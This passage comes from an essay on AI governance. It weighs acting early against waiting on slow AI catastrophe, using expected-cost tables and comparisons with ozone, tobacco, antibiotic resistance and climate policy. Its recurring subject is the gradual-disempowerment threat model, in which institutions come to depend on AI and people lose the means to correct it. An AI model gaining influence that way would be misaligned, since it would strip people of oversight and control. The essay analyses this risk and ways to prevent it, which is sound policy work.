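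0.1 × [50 × (1 − *q*) + 1,000 × *q*] = 5 + 95*q*

| Chance that it is too late (*q*) | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 50 | Wait |
| 20% | 24 | 50 | Wait |
| 47% | About 50 | 50 | About equal |
| 80% | 81 | 50 | Act now |
| 100% | 100 | 50 | Act now |

Waiting is better only if *q* is below about 47%. Two officials could agree on the probability, the damage and the cost of prevention, and still recommend opposite policies if they disagree about *q*. Much of the dispute over slow AI catastrophe is a disagreement of this kind. Tom Davidson would leave most of the work until later because he expects people to learn as the danger unfolds, which implies a low *q*. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the means of correcting the problem, which implies a high *q*.

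*q* also has to include the chance that nobody recognises the danger in time. If the government has a 60% chance of recognising it and then an 80% chance of still being able to act, its overall chance of success is only 48%. *q* is then 52%, which makes waiting the worse choice.

The 47% limit on *q* depends on the other numbers. If the damage were 10,000, as it might be for something permanent, waiting would be better only if *q* were below 4.5%. But if the danger had only a 5% chance of being real and would do damage of 1,000, waiting would be at least as good whatever *q* was. Collingridge would also object that late action should cost more than early action. If late action cost 200, the limit would fall from 47% to 37.5%.

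A government may have a cheaper option than full prevention. Suppose *q* is 80%, and the government can lower it to 30% by spending 5 to keep enough trained staff. The average cost is then 38.5 (5 for the staff plus 33.5 for waiting), which is less than the cost of either acting now or waiting without the staff. *Radical Optionality*, a text on AI governance, makes the general point that uncertainty tempts governments to delay but that delay has its own risks.

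The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis because there are no similar past events and no precise model to base them on. Forecasters' figures often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The example is open to these objections, but it shows that the belief about *q* matters most, and a minister who refuses to estimate *q* and waits is still acting as if it were low.

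The harm that acting early might do is also uncertain. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An official who considered only the expense of enforcing the restrictions would have overlooked the larger potential loss of these uses.

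### Countries that hold back alone

A country that acts early may also lose out to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that rely on people for defence, regulation or economic planning to fall behind governments that give AI more power. If only some countries hold back, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least influence.

How serious this is depends on who benefits from restraint. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) uses this question to explain why the treaty on the ozone layer succeeded and the first major treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions did much less. In a simplified example of the difference, each of ten countries can adopt a limit that costs it 20 and benefits all ten equally.

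| Benefit to each country from one limit | Net gain from acting alone | Net gain per country if all ten act |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 280 |
| 10 | −10 | 80 |
| 1 | −19 | −10 |

If the benefit is 30, a country gains by acting even if nobody else does. According to Sunstein, the United States was in this position on ozone. If the benefit is 10, every country wants the others to act but would lose by acting alone, so they need a binding agreement. Sunstein thinks climate change may be this kind of problem. But influential analyses led American officials to see the 1997 Kyoto Protocol as closer to the last row, a bad deal even if everyone complied. Sunstein is describing the officials' view and does not endorse the figures.

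Rivalry makes restraint harder. Suppose a country that acts alone also loses 15 because a rival overtakes it in trade or military strength. Even in the first row, its gain of 10 becomes a loss of 5. A limit that was worth adopting for domestic reasons is now worth adopting only if the rival agrees to it too.

Many kinds of delegation involve no such rivalry. A benefits office does not lose its claimants to a foreign benefits office, and a country that keeps its human assessors gets most of the protection itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly about safety that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. They saw no rush to adopt AI carelessly in 2025, although they left out military AI, where a race is most plausible. But a slow loss of influence may not provoke the same local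 backlash as a nuclear accident, because voters might not notice it.

### Four slow dangers

If slowness were the main obstacle, governments should have failed about equally with other slow dangers. Their record varies a great deal.

| | Ozone depletion | Tobacco | Antibiotic resistance | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of action | Low compared with the benefits | Low for governments, high for tobacco companies | Moderate, and mostly falls on hospitals, farms and patients | High at first, lower now |
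| Substitutes | Available within years | Nicotine gum and patches, or simply quitting | Few new drugs | Few at first, now cheap solar and wind power |
| Measurement | Direct | Good counts of smokers and deaths | Patchy, especially in poor countries | Good |
| Organised opposition | Strong until the largest producer changed sides | Very strong | Scattered | Very strong |
| Sudden discovery | The ozone hole, 1985 | None, though official reports drew attention | None | None |
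| Result | Almost complete phase-out | Large falls in many countries over decades | Local successes | Falls in some countries, but no lasting global fall by 2025 |

**Ozone depletion.** In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Countries signed a general treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The discovery sped up the process, and countries agreed to binding cuts in Montreal in 1987.

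Substitutes made the CFC cuts affordable. DuPont, which had about a quarter of the CFC market, had identified a replacement by 1976, Dialogue Earth reports. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that the benefits were large enough for rich countries to pay poorer ones to join. By the time Sunstein wrote, emissions had fallen by more than 95%. The leading substitute was a powerful greenhouse gas, so in 2016 countries agreed to phase that down too.

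**Tobacco.** Researchers published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed it in 1964. Cigarette companies fought regulation for decades, but smoking among American adults still fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, without a sudden discovery like that of the ozone hole. Governments could count the deaths and raise money by taxing cigarettes. Some of the people harmed were also well placed to organise. Flight attendants, who breathed passengers' smoke at work, campaigned for the smoking bans that Congress introduced on domestic flights from 1988.

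Tobacco regulation is encouraging because governments overcame a rich industry, but millions of people died because they acted late. Governments could still regulate cigarettes after decades of delay, but they might lose the ability to take work back from AI systems much sooner.

**Antibiotic resistance** most closely resembles delegation. Each prescription may help the patient but adds slightly to a danger that everyone shares. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945, but in 2019 resistant infections still directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths. Companies have little reason to develop a new antibiotic that doctors will keep in reserve.

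Governments have done better where they could identify a use and who was responsible for it. In 1986 Sweden banned farmers from using antibiotics to make animals grow faster, and the European Union completed a similar ban in 2006. England required hospitals to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a resistant bacterium, and in 2004 set a target of halving them by 2008. Hospitals beat the target, mostly through better hygiene and care. The yearly drills suggested earlier for benefits offices would use the same method, since a named manager would have to report a number the public could understand.

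**Climate change** resembles ozone depletion in seven ways, according to Sunstein, including gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, harm to future generations, and the need for many countries to act. He sees the main difference as the balance of perceived costs and benefits. Legal Planet points out that the richest emitters had less self-interested reason to act because the worst effects were likely to fall on poorer countries. Cutting emissions has since become easier, even in countries that are no more concerned about the climate, because the price of solar power fell by almost 90% during the 2010s.

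These cases are evidence that governments can deal with slow dangers. Cheap substitutes and clear responsibility seem to have mattered at least as much as a sudden discovery. But four famous cases are not enough to separate the causes, especially when several favourable conditions occurred together, as they did for ozone.

Few of these advantages apply to a slow AI catastrophe. Its early stages are hard to measure, and companies that sell AI have a strong interest in people delegating more to it. AI is also harder to replace than CFCs were. DuPont could sell a substitute, but for many tasks the alternative to an AI system is a person, who may be slower and cost more. That gap will probably widen as AI improves.

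### Why slow change may be easier to manage

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's dangers to develop slowly enough to leave a lot of time for correction. They distinguish improvements in AI from the products that use it and from people's adoption of those products, which can be slow. Factory owners took nearly forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because they first had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Regulators can also learn from accidents. After the 2010 flash crash, they introduced new rules to halt trading when prices fall too fast.

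*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor restate their argument, says AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to shape the result. They still worry about slow harms, including job losses, concentrated power and weaker democracy. They compare these harms with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but think the harms are "unlikely to be existential".

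Narayanan and Kapoor's adoption figures are old for a technology that changes so quickly, and AI agents now do much longer tasks. Anthropic's rapid delegation of research to Claude is also evidence against their view, but one AI company is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that rapid progress in AI would not refute their view. Rapid adoption across ordinary institutions would be much stronger evidence against it.

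A bigger limitation is that they describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and people still control it, but decline to predict what comes afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues are most worried about that later period, when institutions might no longer need people. Both accounts could be right, about different decades. Slow adoption would still be useful because it would give governments longer to prepare.

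People also have reasons other than extinction to act now. Workers want to keep their jobs, parents want to protect their children from harmful chatbots, and privacy groups oppose automated surveillance. They could all support rules that keep people involved in important decisions, much as flight attendants supported smoking bans because they had to breathe the cabin air. But they might settle for less than is needed to prevent a slow catastrophe. A union could accept generous redundancy pay, which would benefit its members but leave the office without anyone who knew how to do the work.

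Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over restrictions on what AI companies can release. But they acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which they think the US government handles badly. Restrictions are more tempting because a president can sometimes impose them alone. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, slow dangers may be easier to correct in principle, but governments may still struggle to correct them because they are bad at ordinary administration.

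### Limits on delegation

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems may own or do without human involvement. They expect such limits to be mainly stopgaps. The more value a rule gives up, the more reason companies have to evade it, and a rule that few countries adopt may move the work to countries without it.

These objections are weaker for public services that have no foreign competitors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the US government to get Congress's approval before deploying AI in certain high-risk settings. The institute argues that legislators cannot foresee every design choice, so they should not have to write all the rules in advance. Congress would vote while the system was still easy to refuse, which addresses Collingridge's dilemma. The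 vote would also set a date for the decision and make somebody responsible for it. Congress would still know little about the long-term effects, so it would need to be able to withdraw its approval, and the agency would need to remain able to work without the system.

Badly drawn limits can do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a rule that treats every decision as either automated or human discourages better forms of oversight. An office might have staff approve every claim with little scrutiny, when carefully checking every tenth claim would catch more mistakes.

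### Taxes on AI revenue

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing revenue from AI, partly to pay for human participation in important sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with them about the danger, suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

A tax alone might not keep people in work. If an AI system handles a claim for 10 and an officer handles it for 30, the AI system still costs half as much after a tax of 5 per claim. But the revenue could pay for officers to handle a tenth of the claims. If AI systems handle 9,000 claims out of 10,000, the tax raises 45,000. Paying the extra 15 per claim for officers to handle the other 1,000 would use 15,000 of that, leaving 30,000.

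Officials would have to decide what counts as AI revenue, for example when an airline uses AI to set its fares. Companies could move their profits abroad, so large taxes would work better with international agreement. A government that came to rely on the revenue might become less dependent on its citizens, as can happen with oil. Paying some of the money directly to people, or into a fund that ministers cannot easily draw on, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

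### Faster and slower democracy

Faster democratic processes would lower *q*, because a parliament that can act within a year is less likely to be too late than one that needs five. Kulveit and colleagues recommend making these processes more representative as well, and developing forecasting tools that help people anticipate the effects of a decision.

Sahoo proposes the opposite for the most important decisions, arguing that people should have to deliberate over them even if AI could make them faster, because institutions lose the ability to deliberate if they never practise it. Both proposals make sense if they apply to different decisions. A government needs to be able to suspend a harmful AI system quickly, but it can take its time before dismissing the last people who could do the system's work. Speeding up all decisions would make both the suspension and the dismissals easier, and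 would also help a new majority remove protections that an earlier one had introduced.

### Prevention bodies with protected budgets

Governments tend to move money and staff from prevention to crises. To stop this, Sahoo proposes prevention bodies with constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. He accepts that this would be wasteful, since the bodies would keep their money even when it was needed more in an emergency. In his simulation, which leaves no room for recovery, weaker measures such as better procedures for challenging AI decisions only delay the point of no return to 25–35 years. This result is poor evidence that protected budgets would do better.

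Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after a single five-year term. This gives some support for making such bodies hard for later politicians to abolish. A protected body could survive a change in political mood, but voters would also find it harder to correct. Parson sees a similar trade-off in giving technical experts more authority over new technologies. He thinks some shift of this kind is necessary, provided that regulators can tighten or loosen the rules as they learn.

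### The missing plan

Both sides of the debate could support some inexpensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, which they think would help whatever happens with AI. Kulveit and colleagues also want to monitor human influence. Like the cheap option in the waiting example, these measures improve the chance of acting in time without anyone having to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Yet in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were still waiting for concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides supported.

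Monitoring only helps if there is something to do when the warning comes. Kulveit and colleagues write on their website that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They still believe people can intervene, but say nobody has a convincing picture of how institutions could use very capable AI and remain under human influence. 80,000 Hours is also unsure which measures would work, and suggests that most people who want to help should do research for now. By contrast, the negotiators in Montreal knew which gases to cut and could measure whether countries were cutting them, although they did not have every substitute they needed.
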